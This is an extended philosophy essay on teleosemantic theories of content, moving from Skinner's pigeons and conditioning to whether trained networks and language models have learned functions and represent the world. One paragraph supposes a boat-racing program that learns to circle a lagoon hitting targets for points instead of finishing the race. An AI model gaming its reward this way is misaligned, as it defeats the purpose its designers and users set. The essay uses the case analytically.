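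Skinner thought that each bird did more of whatever it had happened to be doing when the food arrived. This made it more likely that the bird would be doing the same thing when food next arrived, which Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe as a positive feedback loop. One bird began hopping from side to side while the clock delivered food once a minute. After Skinner turned off the clock, it hopped more than 10,000 times before nearly stopping. The hopping returned when he turned the clock on again. But after he extinguished it a second time, the food strengthened a different response, walking about the cage, and the hopping never came back.

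Skinner says that the bird behaves as if its behaviour caused the food. Papineau's account has trouble treating this as an error, although it looks like a clear one. As with the pigeon that turned in circles, learning can't have selected the movement for bringing food, though the movement would count as a failure if it had a derived function. Hopping never brought food under any condition, so there is no such condition to be the content of the state behind it. We could relax the definition and say that the function of hopping is to have food follow it, but then the bird would have been right while the clock was running, and its behaviour still wouldn't count as superstition.

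The hopping bird paused for 10 to 20 seconds after eating and then hopped rapidly until the next food came. Presumably some inner state kept track of the time and gained control of the hopping. That state was a reliable sign of food during training, so on Dretske's account its content could be *food is coming*, which would be true during training and false during the long extinction. If the indicator is just connected directly to the movement, nothing in the bird represents hopping as a cause of food. So although the bird's only mistake during training seems to be about what hopping had to do with the food, it has no representation that could be false on that point.

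Later psychologists doubted Skinner's explanation of the behaviour. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and kept detailed records. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Letter/Observer Forum*, the birds all pecked when food was due, rather than each behaving in its own way, because pigeons are biologically disposed to peck when food is imminent. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that this was stimulus substitution, in which an animal responds to a sign of food much as it responds to food. In other experiments, birds that had directed their movements at the wall circled instead when the hopper was in the middle of a large chamber's floor, much as pigeons do when looking for food on the ground. Steele (2019) notes that Skinner's report leaves out many details of his method.

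If these psychologists are right, the pigeons had learned when food was coming and responded with movements from their natural feeding behavior. Those movements would not have been selected by their consequences, even accidentally, so the case would be more like Pavlov's dogs than a rat pressing a bar. It would then be a mistake to rely heavily on Skinner's birds as examples of learned misrepresentation.

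The philosophical difficulty can also arise with people. Skinner compares the pigeons to a card player with a ritual for changing his luck, and a few coincidences could strengthen such a ritual. If the player believes that the ritual brings good cards, Papineau can explain his mistake, because the concepts in that belief get their functions from elsewhere. If the player performs the ritual without any such belief, Papineau again cannot identify a false state.

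### One bite

Suppose a dog bites a boy, and from then on he is terrified of dogs, including an old spaniel that has never hurt anyone. Many people would say his fear misrepresents the spaniel as dangerous.

On Dretske's account, because of the bite, a state that indicates dogs now makes the boy run away. If the state means *there is a dog*, it is correct about the spaniel. It would be false if it meant *I am about to be bitten*, but it never indicated that, since most dogs don't bite. The fact that a bite occurred with the state when the boy learned to run away doesn't settle what the state means, because that occasion had many other features. The dog was also brown, wet and next to a gate, and nothing in the boy's history yet shows which of these features the state is about.

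Papineau's account doesn't give the fear a learned function at this stage either. The bite created the fear, but running from dogs had not yet benefited the boy. The fear might have a function derived from an evolved mechanism for avoiding whatever has caused injury. Its content could then be *danger*, which is false of the spaniel.

Suppose the boy also starts crossing the road to avoid dogs, and the relief he feels each time strengthens the habit. Learning has then selected crossing the road for bringing relief. It brings relief whether or not the dog is dangerous, so the habit works perfectly by its learned standard. As an adult, he decides that his fear is absurd and pays a therapist to remove it. If functions provide only descriptive norms, we can call the habit a success even though he wants to be rid of it. His wish would be hard to reconcile with that success if the habit's function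 entailed that he ought to cross the road.

The same is true of a habit whose rewards harm the animal. A family gives its dog scraps whenever it begs, and the dog becomes dangerously fat. Learning selected begging because it brings scraps, so begging still performs its function. The state that makes the dog beg is true on Papineau's account if begging will get it food, and true on Dretske's if the family is eating. It would be strange if the dog became less able to recognise dinner as its health declined. This is a reason not to adopt Wright's amended theory for learned functions, at least if the benefit he requires must be good for the animal as a whole.

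### What extinction leaves behind

When pressing a lever no longer brings food, a rat presses it less and less. The rat's learning mechanism is working as it should, so this decline isn't a malfunction. It is harder to say whether the few remaining presses still have the function of bringing food.

If recent selection determines function, the penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, and the rat's pressing may lose its function after a day without reward, because recent experience has been selecting against it. The first and tenth unrewarded presses would still be failures, but after enough of them pressing would have no function, and further unrewarded presses would not count as failures. The standard of correctness would gradually fall to match actual performance, which the normativity requirement was meant to rule out.

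A better answer comes from asking why the response is still there. Penguins still have flippers because flippers help them swim, so swimming has replaced flying in the explanation. Nothing has replaced food in explaining the rat's last presses. Extinction explains why these presses are rare, but the rat makes them at all because pressing once brought food. The presses therefore keep their function until the response disappears or another effect begins to sustain it. On Papineau's account, this makes the state behind the last press as false as the state behind the first unrewarded one. On Dretske's account, C is true every time the light comes on, and its content plays less and less part in what the rat does.

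This answer works for presses that still occur. A response that has disappeared may return quickly when food is available again, as the pigeon's hopping did after its first extinction, so some part of the learned connection may have survived. It is much less clear whether that part keeps its function while it has no effect on behaviour.

### Truth and practical success

Papineau identifies a belief's truth condition with the condition in which the belief performs its function. Tyler Burge and Alvin Plantinga, whom he cites as critics, object that a belief can perform its biological function without being true. Evolution favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, and a false representation might do that as well as a true one.

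Papineau divides the objection into three kinds of case. In the first, most representations of a certain type are false, and he supposes that vervet monkeys' eagle calls are like this. He replies that only the true calls bring the benefit that explains why the monkeys have them, so being false is not the calls' function.

This reply also works for learned responses such as bar pressing, because only rewarded presses sustain the habit. But it fails for some kinds of avoidance. When the boy crosses the road, he feels relief whether or not he has avoided a bite, so false alarms strengthen his habit as much as true ones do. The difference between true and false alarms does affect natural selection, because monkeys that ignore real eagles leave fewer descendants. But the boy's learning depends on what he feels, so the difference can affect it only if he sometimes stays near a dog and finds out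 what happens. Otherwise, it is hard to see how learning alone could make his state represent danger rather than whatever frightens him.

The second kind of case is lucky success. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. Its belief that there was water in the stream was false, yet it got its drink. Papineau replies that the monkey's thirst-quenching mechanism has achieved its end, but the belief has not performed its own function, which is to fit the monkey's behaviour to water *in the stream*. Similarly, an insect's camouflage might save it by delighting a child whose laughter scares away a bird, but camouflage isn't supposed to work that way.

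One piece of luck can greatly change which effects explain a learned habit, though it makes almost no difference to which effects explain an evolved trait. If the monkey has found water in the stream six times and in the pool four times, luck accounts for four of the ten drinks that have strengthened its habit of going that way. Its state may now mean only *there is water in that direction*. If the stream was dry from the beginning, luck accounts for all ten. Papineau's reply therefore works only if a function was already in place when the luck occurred. A monkey that has separate concepts of water and of the stream, and uses them in other ways too, may well have such a function, but a simpler animal that has just begun to learn may not.

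The third kind of case is the hardest. Suppose that most psychologically healthy people have an inflated view of their social standing, and that this keeps them enterprising. Their belief is then useful because it is false. Papineau replies that a trait can have two functions, as large earlobes might help with both hearing and regulating temperature. The belief serves to encourage people, which it does when it is false, but it also serves to guide action towards whatever they currently want, which requires it to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because he wrongly believes that everyone admires him will not get the money.

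If beliefs in general evolved to guide action, this is a good reply. But suppose a man believes that he sings beautifully, and learning has preserved the belief only because it makes him feel good. He has never sung in public or done anything else that depended on how well he sings. The belief's own history gives it the function of cheering him up but no function of guiding action. Papineau can still give it the right truth condition through the concepts of singing and beauty, which have guided the man in other matters, or through an evolved system for forming beliefs. But Papineau can't derive that truth condition from what preserved this particular belief, because the man would have enjoyed the belief just as much whether or not it was true.

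## Which artificial systems would have learned functions

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, turning the matter there into an exact physical duplicate of him. Swampman, as he called it, returns the greetings of Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. But it has no ancestors and no past. If functions depend on history, Swampman has no functions, and if content depends on functions, nothing in its head is about anything. Davidson accepted this conclusion. Many philosophers find it hard to believe and see Swampman as a reason to reject any historical theory of content.

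On a purely evolutionary account, Swampman never represents anything. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, attributes a similar view to Millikan and Neander, who think that learning cannot start without perceptual abilities that already have functions from evolution. However, Millikan's own definition of a function may leave room for Swampman to represent things. On a learning account, Swampman has no content at first but can acquire some.

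Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates the change with two monkeys that appear by chance in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At first, neither gets anything right or wrong. But once the first monkey has caught and eaten some grapes, that success helps explain why it still reaches for them, and its next miss is a real failure. Swampman would acquire functions in the same way, bit by bit. After an hour it might have states about the cups and doors it had used, while the state that would make it answer "Paris" to a question about France still had no content.

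Lalor thinks content could come much faster. If Swampman waves at a fly, its hand keeps moving only because the fly is there, and Lalor argues that within moments Swampman's state is about the fly. But the waving has no learned function in Papineau's sense, because it doesn't continue as a result of anything it has achieved.

Papineau used to say that a good theory may justify rejecting intuitions about Swampman, as zoology justified rejecting the idea that whales are fish. By 2016 he preferred a reply much like Millikan's, that teleosemantics is a claim about what representation actually is, so an imaginary Swampman is no more an objection to it than imaginary water made of XYZ is to chemistry. He admits that if there were a real Swampman, teleosemantics "would simply be false", because Swampman would use its states to get what it wanted, just as other people do, and so not all representing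 creatures would share a history of selection.

Papineau thinks that nothing so complex could arise by chance. This is surely true of people, but a small artificial network could. Suppose a network has ten connections, each either on or off, and only one of the 1,024 possible settings performs some task. A program that sets the connections at random will produce a working network about once in a thousand attempts. If an engineer keeps running the program until a network works, the engineer has selected that network, but sometimes the first attempt will succeed. With 100 connections and one working setting, the chance falls to about one in 10³⁰. Papineau can reply that ten connections are too few to represent anything and that networks complex enough to represent things never arise this way. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend on how complex a system must be to represent anything.

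### Dretske on machines

In his 1985 address "Machines and the Mental", Dretske argued that computers don't even add. A pocket calculator, for example, turns "7 + 5" into "12", but it would go through the same steps whatever the symbols stood for. The symbols mean numbers to the person pressing the keys, who uses the calculator to add. For the machine itself to add, the symbols would have to mean something to the machine, and their meaning would have to help explain what it does. The opera singer's words fail the second condition because their meaning plays no part in breaking the glass.

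Dretske's 1994 paper "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works" looks for a recipe for a mind whose ingredients do not already include one. Some ingredients are easy to find. Even a simple instrument can be selective about what it indicates. A compass, for example, indicates the direction of the pole but not the location of polar bears, even if they all live at the pole. It is harder to find something that can get things wrong without relying on a purpose that a person gave it. Dretske again appeals to natural functions, and he relies on learning to make an indicator's information matter to what the system does.

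This account doesn't seem to exclude machines that learn. Yet Butlin (2022) reports in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Dretske claimed in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible. Dretske argued that intelligence has to be a product of learning, and that nothing artificial can be such a product. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, which are networks of simple units. The argument is also weak, because an engineer who builds a learning machine doesn't necessarily make what the machine goes on to learn.

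### Pandas and video games

Butlin directly applies Dretske's account of recruitment to machines. On his reading, an output counts as an action if the system has learned to produce it in response to an inner state, partly because that state correlates with something in the environment.

Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input. For each picture, AlexNet assigned a probability to every category. The training algorithm then compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Eventually a certain pattern of activity correlated with pictures of pandas and caused the answer "panda", and it came to cause that answer because of this correlation. AlexNet thus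 seems to meet Dretske's conditions, although Butlin thinks it is plainly not an agent.

This is a problem for Dretske's theory of action, but perhaps not for his theory of content, since a state might represent something without belonging to an agent. The rat already had an inner state that indicated the light, whereas AlexNet's training had to build the panda pattern as well as connect it to an answer. Strictly, "recruitment" describes only the connecting. But the pattern still controls the answer because of what it correlates with, which is what Dretske's explanation requires.

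Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN was trained by reinforcement learning, which provides rewards without specifying the correct move. It received the screen image and the score, and had to learn which moves led to points, including those that didn't score immediately.

Suppose that opening a door earns 10 points and ends the game, but needs a key, and picking up the key earns nothing. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the score to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it changes that estimate in the direction of

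R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ reduces the value of later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. If γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0 and each change is half the size of this quantity, learning might go as follows:

1. The system happens to open the door. The formula gives 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 5.
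2. In the next game it picks up the key. The formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25.
3. It opens the door again. The formula gives 10 + 0 − 5 = 5, and the estimate for opening the door rises to 7.5.
4. When it next picks up the key, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5, and the estimate for picking up the key rises to 4.5.

If the system could instead grab a coin that was worth 1 point but ended the game, its estimate for the coin would never rise above 1. It therefore learns to pick up the key, which brings no immediate reward, because this makes later reward possible.

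Butlin proposes that an agent's learning must be sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs. AlexNet's learning could not be, because its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. For the same reason, he denies that a language model trained only to predict the next word is an agent, though he notes that some models also go through reinforcement learning.

Butlin thinks that supervised learning and reinforcement learning can both give functions to features of a network, but that only reinforcement learning gives the whole system goals. On his view, then, functions don't depend on agency. The distinction between the two kinds of training fits Papineau's theory fairly well. DQN picks up the key because doing so has led to points, much as the rat presses the bar because pressing has led to food. It is less clear that AlexNet's answers have ever had any results.

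### One weight

AlexNet's training used gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error. The simplest possible case has one weight, *w*, which is also the network's output. Suppose that *w* starts at 0 and the output should be 1. A common measure of error, or loss, is half the square of the difference:

L = ½(1 − *w*)²

The slope of this loss is −(1 − *w*). The algorithm moves *w* against the slope, and with a step size of 0.5 it adds half the remaining error each time:

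| Weight | Remaining error | Loss | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.031 | +0.125 |

Gradient descent changes the weight because of its effect on the error, but it never compares candidate values, such as 0.4 and 0.5, to see which does better. A selection procedure might make three networks with weights of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, find that their losses were 1.125, 0.5 and 0.125, and keep the third. It would also arrive at 0.5, but it would have kept that weight because it did better than the others. In gradient descent, a weight of 0.5 has had no effects before the algorithm sets it, and once the network has used it to produce an output, the algorithm replaces it with 0.75.

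Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is enough like natural selection to satisfy teleosemantics. They say that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing loss, as a biological trait does from its role in survival. They accept that mutations are random and changes to weights are not, but think this difference is irrelevant, because an optimisation process "creates a clear sense of a goal" in both cases.

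They are right that randomness doesn't matter. If every mutation happened to be helpful, natural selection could still favour the most helpful ones. But the one-weight example shows that gradient descent has no variants to choose between, which is a more important difference. Optimisation is also not enough to create a function. A ball that rolls into a hollow follows a slope to its lowest point too, and nobody thinks its position has the function of keeping it low.

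Shea's account does better here because it doesn't require rivals or count everything that settles into a stable state. He calls an outcome a stabilised function of a system if producing it in the past has systematically contributed to evolutionary success, to an organism's survival or, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it. An outcome is a task function only if the system also produces it in response to different inputs and in different external conditions. Shea allows deliberate design as an alternative to stabilisation, but doesn't use it to explain original content. He gives the example of a ball that shakes itself to the bottom of a crater, which he excludes because it isn't sensitive to inputs.

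The network with one weight has only one situation to respond to, so it has no task function either. AlexNet is a better candidate because it outputs "panda" for pictures that differ in many ways. Shea also allows learning from near misses, where an outcome close to the right one makes the right one more likely next time. Gradient descent works in roughly this way, using a wrong output of 0.5 to bring the next output closer to 1.

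Garson and Papineau's conditions are harder to meet, because they require a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Weights can compete in a way. Suppose a second weight joins the first, both start at 0 and the output is their sum. With a step size of 0.25, both weights rise towards 0.5. But if the first weight is already at 1 when the second joins, there is no error left and the second stays at 0. The same thing happened to the redundant light in Kamin's blocking experiment, and the mathematics is the same. With one signal, an αβ of 0.5 and a λ of 1, the Rescorla–Wagner rule produces the weights in the table.

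However, a weight that stays at 0 still exists. To apply Garson and Papineau's conditions, we would have to say that a pathway's influence on the output is the thing that lasts, and that the pathway keeps this influence because of what it has done. This becomes more plausible late in training, when the algorithm barely changes successful combinations of weights but keeps altering the others.

The resemblance to Rescorla and Wagner's rule suggests that Garson and Papineau would treat supervised learning like classical conditioning, which they think produces only derived functions. AlexNet received the same label for an image whatever it answered, just as Pavlov's dogs got their food regardless of how they responded. Reinforcement learning is more like operant conditioning. DQN could try different moves in the same situation, and those that led to points became more frequent. This is competition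 among responses, even if gradient descent adjusts the weights. On Garson and Papineau's view, then, the case for learned functions is much stronger for DQN than for AlexNet.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take Shea's more permissive approach. They note that his answer about Swampman removes one obstacle to content in language models, since a system can acquire functions through learning without having evolved. They add that a state's function depends on how the rest of the system uses it, so researchers would have to identify that use before they could say what the state represents.

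### Borrowed purposes

The objection to learned functions in machines is that they are derived from the designers' purposes, like the function of a thermostat. On this view, AlexNet's functions come from its training algorithm, which got its own function from the people who designed it. Even DQN learned to seek points because its designers had decided to reward points. Papineau says that codes and computer languages represent what they do because conscious designers made them for that purpose, and a critic might say the same of a trained network.

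But people also decide what laboratory animals learn. An experimenter arranged for the rat's bar to deliver food only when the light was on, and neither Dretske nor Papineau would say that the rat's state gets its content from the experimenter. The critic could reply that evolution, not the experimenter, made food rewarding, whereas an engineer chooses both the task and what counts as success.

Selective breeding is a better comparison, because a breeder also chooses what counts as success. Dunlap and Stephens bred fruit flies that were better at learning from whichever kind of signal the experimenters had made reliable. This ability has a function because it helped earlier flies leave descendants, and it would have had the same function if a change in the climate had produced the same conditions. Breeding also doesn't always favour what the breeder intends. Someone who wanted calm dogs might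 keep choosing deaf ones without realising it, because deaf dogs don't react to noises. Selection would then have favoured deafness because it made the dogs appear calm.

The same test works for machines. If a strip of metal fell into a furnace and happened to switch it on in cold weather, it would not have the function of controlling the temperature, because nobody put it there for that purpose and nothing has yet favoured it for doing so. A thermostat's function therefore depends on somebody's intention. The designers' intentions also explain why DQN had the training it did, but if its scoring system had come about by accident, the same moves would still have led to points and become more frequent for that reason.

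What a system learns can also conflict with what its designer wanted. Suppose an engineer wants a program to win boat races in a video game and rewards it for scoring points. The program learns to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this scores more than finishing the race. The engineer will say that the program is failing, but it is succeeding by the standard it learned, since it came to circle more often because circling earned points. If all its functions came from the engineer's purpose, we could say only that it is failing.

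The objection is stronger against supervised learning, because people have to supply the correct answers. If they had labelled every red panda "panda", AlexNet would have learned to give that answer for red pandas, and by the standard of its training that answer would have been right. This resembles Fodor's complaint that Dretske's 1981 theory made content depend on which responses a teacher intended to reward. However, the algorithm responds only to the labels, not to what people meant by them. An assistant who carelessly labelled a thousand red pandas "panda" would have had the same effect on AlexNet as one who did it on purpose.

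The result still depends in a sense on designers, since they gave the learning algorithm its function. Butlin points out that every real form of learning gets its function from either natural selection or design, and he thinks this should make us more confident that what learning produces has functions. He may be right, but this supports only the claim that machines have derived functions. For a machine to have original content, the training itself must be able to create a function.

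### When training stops

Shea describes a simple robot that is useful for comparing programmed and trained systems. It moves along a line and stops at a place that depends on a number in its memory. In one version, this number changes at random from time to time until the robot happens to stop at a power source and recharge, which makes the number permanent. We can compare a robot that learned its number this way with one whose programmer typed it in, and with one that starts searching again whenever it fails to recharge.

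| Robot | Why it goes to a certain place | What happens if someone moves the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed | The programmer typed in the location | It fails by the programmer's standard |
| Trained, then fixed | Going there once brought power | It fails by the standard its training set, and goes on failing |
| Still learning | Going there has brought power | It fails at first, then finds the charger and acquires a new function |

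The programmed robot can fail from the start, as Langley's apparatus did, if the programmer mistypes the location, but the trained robot must succeed at least once to acquire its learned function.

However, the programmed robot may be able to acquire functions of its own without learning. Each recharge keeps it running, which helps explain why it is still there to make another trip. Shea's definition counts contributions to survival only for organisms, but he treats recharging as such a contribution when he discusses the toy robot. If he dropped the restriction to organisms, even a hand-coded machine could acquire functions that did not come from its programmer.

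Engineers often stop training a network once it performs well and then use it with fixed weights. Butlin thinks such a system can still be an agent even though it can no longer learn, because its agency depends on whether its outputs come from the right kind of learning. On his view, it becomes an agent gradually as it learns and remains one afterwards. The same reasoning applies to functions. If a drug stopped the rat from learning anything more, the rat could still be wrong about whether pressing would bring food.

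This is less satisfactory for anyone who agrees with Bauer that real norms influence what they apply to. If someone moves its charger, the robot with a fixed memory will keep going to the wrong place until its battery runs out, and none of these failures will change what it does. The robot that keeps learning will correct itself, but its standard of correctness will also change, as the rat's did when the experimenter rewired its box. A system that learns very quickly might have few functions that last long enough for it to fail at them more than once or twice.

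Cao, in *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, proposes that a trait's function is what it is *now* under selection pressure to do, which would allow systems with no history to have functions. In machine learning, the pressure comes from the measure of success and the algorithm that adjusts the weights to improve the network's score on it. A network that arose by chance could therefore have functions as soon as it was subject to such pressure. But a network with fixed weights is under no pressure, because nothing will change them however badly it performs. Cao could say that it would be under pressure if training resumed. But training could resume with many different goals, and only the network's past seems to explain why one of them sets the standard for its performance.

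A network with fixed weights is also easy to copy. The copy has never learned anything, but it has its weights because the original had them, and if the original's weights had been different, so would the copy's. Unlike a chance duplicate, it therefore meets Kingsbury's minimum conditions for being a copy. If copies inherit functions, as Millikan thinks, every copy of a trained network can have the functions the original acquired.

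Engineers can also copy a network's behaviour without copying its weights. Butlin imagines recording how a reinforcement learning system behaves in each situation and using supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. He says the second network is not an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to the consequences of its moves. But like a network with copied weights, it behaves as it does because the original behaved that way, so it isn't obvious why copying the weights should preserve something that copying the behaviour loses.

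The difference appears when the original makes a mistake. Suppose the system that learned to fetch the key always takes a wrong turn in one room, and the second network learns from a complete record of its moves. A copy of the original's weights will take the same wrong turn, which is a failure by the standard it inherits, scoring points. But the second network's training corrected every departure from the record, so taking that turn is correct by the standard of its training.

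## What trained language models would represent

A language model's training begins with a stage called pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much as a network can learn from a record of another system's moves. After each stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the one that did come next more probable. If the text contains a mistake, repeating the mistake is correct by the standard of this training.

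Even if pre-training gives a model's inner states functions, we still have to ask what they represent. For example, researchers might find a state, F, that occurs when a model reads about Lyon, Marseille or Toulouse but not Milan, and that makes words like "France" and "French" more probable. The obvious suggestion is that F represents a city as being in France, but it might instead represent that the city's name turns up in certain contexts, or that people believe the city is in France.

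For Lyon, all three contents are true. Geneva is in Switzerland, and people know it is, but it is French-speaking and almost surrounded by France, so its name often occurs near "French" and "France". Now imagine a small Belgian town that an old atlas put on the wrong side of the border, and suppose nearly everyone who has written about it since has copied the mistake. If F occurs in response to all three names, its content determines when it is correct:

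| City | *The city is in France* | *The name occurs in French contexts* | *People believe the city is in France* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | True | True | True |
| Geneva | False | True | False |
| The Belgian town | False | True | True |

### Predicting the text

The Belgian town's actual location makes no difference to pre-training. The usual measure of error for one prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that nine in ten sentences about the town's location end with "France" and one in ten with "Belgium". A model that gives "France" a probability of 0.9 and "Belgium" 0.1 has an average error of about 0.33. A model that reverses these probabilities, and so favours the truth, has an average error of about 2.08. The algorithm will therefore push the model towards "France".

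This suggests that the states of a pre-trained model are about text. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory defends a view of this kind about embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use in place of words. The paper analyses one algorithm for producing embeddings and, like Papineau, starts from how a representation's consumer uses it. Mallory argues that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe something and direct a response at the same time, as a bee's dance does. According to Mallory, an embedding describes a fact about the contexts in which a word appears.

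Mallory adds that changes in embeddings correspond to changes in what they represent, as changes in the dance do. For example, the step from the embedding for "France" to the one for "Paris" is often similar to the step from "Italy" to "Rome". If Mallory is right, this step corresponds to a difference between the contexts in which the words appear, rather than to the relation between a country and its capital.

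F is at most a feature of an embedding, and Mallory distinguishes the contents of features from the content of the whole embedding. The natural extension of Mallory's view is that F means that a name occurs in the contexts typical of French cities, so F would be correct about Geneva.

This extension is less convincing for a whole language model. Simple algorithms give each word a single embedding, so "Paris" has the same one in a guide to the Louvre and in an article about Paris, Texas. A language model's internal states also depend on the surrounding words, so F might occur when the model processes the guide but not the article. In that case F can't represent a fact about the word "Paris" in general, though it could still represent something about the text, such as that "French" is likely to come up soon.

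*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, similarly argues that language models as a whole have trouble meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history, and that pre-trained models' states represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words occur together. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) think training can produce structures more sophisticated than statistics about short runs of words. They cite grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later learns a general solution. But a sophisticated state can still have the function of predicting text, so grokking doesn't show that such states represent anything beyond text.

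Papineau identifies content by asking what makes the output succeed. F makes the model predict "France", which succeeds by the standard of pre-training if "France" comes next. F therefore means something like *the text will continue with "France"*. This isn't quite a fact about co-occurrence, because "Geneva is a city in" seldom continues with "France", even if "Geneva" and "France" often appear near each other.

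On Dretske's account, F represents what it indicated when learning put it in control of the output, and here the answer is less definite. F occurred with cities that are in France, but also with names that writers connect with France. Dretske's 1986 argument about new signs helps a little. An English sentence, a French one, a postcode or the name of a mayor might each put the model into F, and these have little in common as text. They are all signs that the city is in France, but also that people believe it is, and every sign reaches the model through something people wrote. The argument therefore gives Dretske a reason to think F indicates something beyond the text, but it doesn't settle whether that is what people believe about the city or where the city is.

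### Learning from testimony

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment to argue that text alone can't connect a model with the world. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, and its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

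Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue against this conclusion. The final version of the paper, published in 2026, takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A model's inner states can be about something in the world, regardless of how people interpret them, if

- the states stand in appropriate causal and informational relations to that thing, and
- a history of selection has given them the function of carrying this information.

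A language model can meet the first condition indirectly. Some of the people who wrote about Lyon had been there, and others had learned about it from someone else. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. Humans differ in that they learn much, but not everything, from others. But indirect information is still information, so the objection bears more on the second condition than on the first.

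Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively claim that pre-training can meet the second condition, but only in limited domains. Their best example is a model trained on the moves of a board game such as Othello. The model receives only the names of the moves, not the board. In a 2026 post about the paper, they explain that research has shown that such models' states can encode the position on the board and that these states affect the moves the models predict. Tracking the position helps a model predict the next move, so training may have selected these states because they track it.

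The argument works well for Othello because the moves determine the position. If every game in the record follows the rules, a state that is right about the moves so far must also be right about where the pieces should be. But the text about the Belgian town doesn't determine which country the town is in, and a state that tracked its real location would make the model's predictions worse. The Othello example therefore gives little support to the view that pre-training makes F about France.

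Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a model can acquire such functions from a prompt, without any change to its weights. Someone might write "Lyon: yes, Milan: no, Toulouse:" and let the model continue. Whether its answer is correct depends on where Toulouse is. But the model gets no feedback, so F is not selected for having produced a correct answer. If F has the function of sorting cities here, that function must be derived, like that of a chameleon's new colour. We would then have to show that pre-training gave the model a mechanism for doing whatever task the prompt sets, and not just for continuing the text as people would.

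### Pleasing the raters

After pre-training, companies usually fine-tune a model, that is, train it further for a narrower purpose. In one common method, people compare the model's answers, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. Raters are supposed to look for accuracy, among other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think the case for content about the world is stronger for fine-tuning than for pre-training. If F helps the model give accurate answers about Lyon, and raters favour accurate answers, then F persists because it carries information about where Lyon is. F would mean *this city is in France*, and would be false of both Geneva and the Belgian town.

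Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a language model has content, since fine-tuning is not what makes these models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is a separate matter, because many simple organisms have states with content. On a theory of learned functions, this is a good reply, because a little learning can be enough to produce a function, as it was for the monkey that appeared in a swamp and acquired its first function after only a few grapes.

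But a small amount of training may give functions to only a few states. If no rater saw an answer about a French city, it is hard to see how fine-tuning could have favoured F for being accurate about French cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar result. They imagine two models with identical weights, one produced by pre-training and fine-tuning and the other, by coincidence, by pre-training alone. They conclude that states that get their content from fine-tuning in the first model lack that content in the second.

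*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* agrees that fine-tuning changes what a model represents, but argues that it redirects representation towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's answers. (The paper also argues that a system doesn't have to represent the world to understand things about it.) Papineau's test supports this view of fine-tuning. A rater who shares the atlas's mistake will prefer "France" to "Belgium" as an answer about the Belgian town, so approval depends on where the rater believes the town is, whether or not the belief is true.

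The training algorithm responds only to the ratings, even though, as Coelho Mollo and Millière could point out, raters are trying to reward the truth. AlexNet's algorithm likewise responded only to the labels. And if the raters' intentions did set the standard for F, F's content would derive from the content of those intentions.

A better defence uses an analogy. Suppose an experimenter feeds a rat by hand when it presses the bar, but only if he sees that the light is on. The rat's food now depends on what the experimenter believes, but it would still be strange to say that the rat's inner state represents his beliefs. Dretske would say that it represents the light, and that the experimenter's belief is only part of how the rat gets its food. Perhaps F likewise represents France, and the raters' beliefs are only part of how the model gets its feedback.

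However, the rat can see the light for itself. If the experimenter once imagines a light that isn't there, the rat's inner state doesn't change to match his belief. F does depend on what people believe, because all the model's information about the Belgian town also came from people. The atlas's error therefore passed from the writers and raters to the model.

Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem if the task's result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A geography quiz wouldn't help, because somebody had to write the answers. But suppose a model arranges deliveries and receives a reward whenever a parcel arrives. F makes the model pay for French postage. When it does this for a parcel to the Belgian town, the post office returns the parcel. People created the border, but the atlas's mistake didn't change where it is. After enough returned parcels, F stops occurring in response to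 the town's name.

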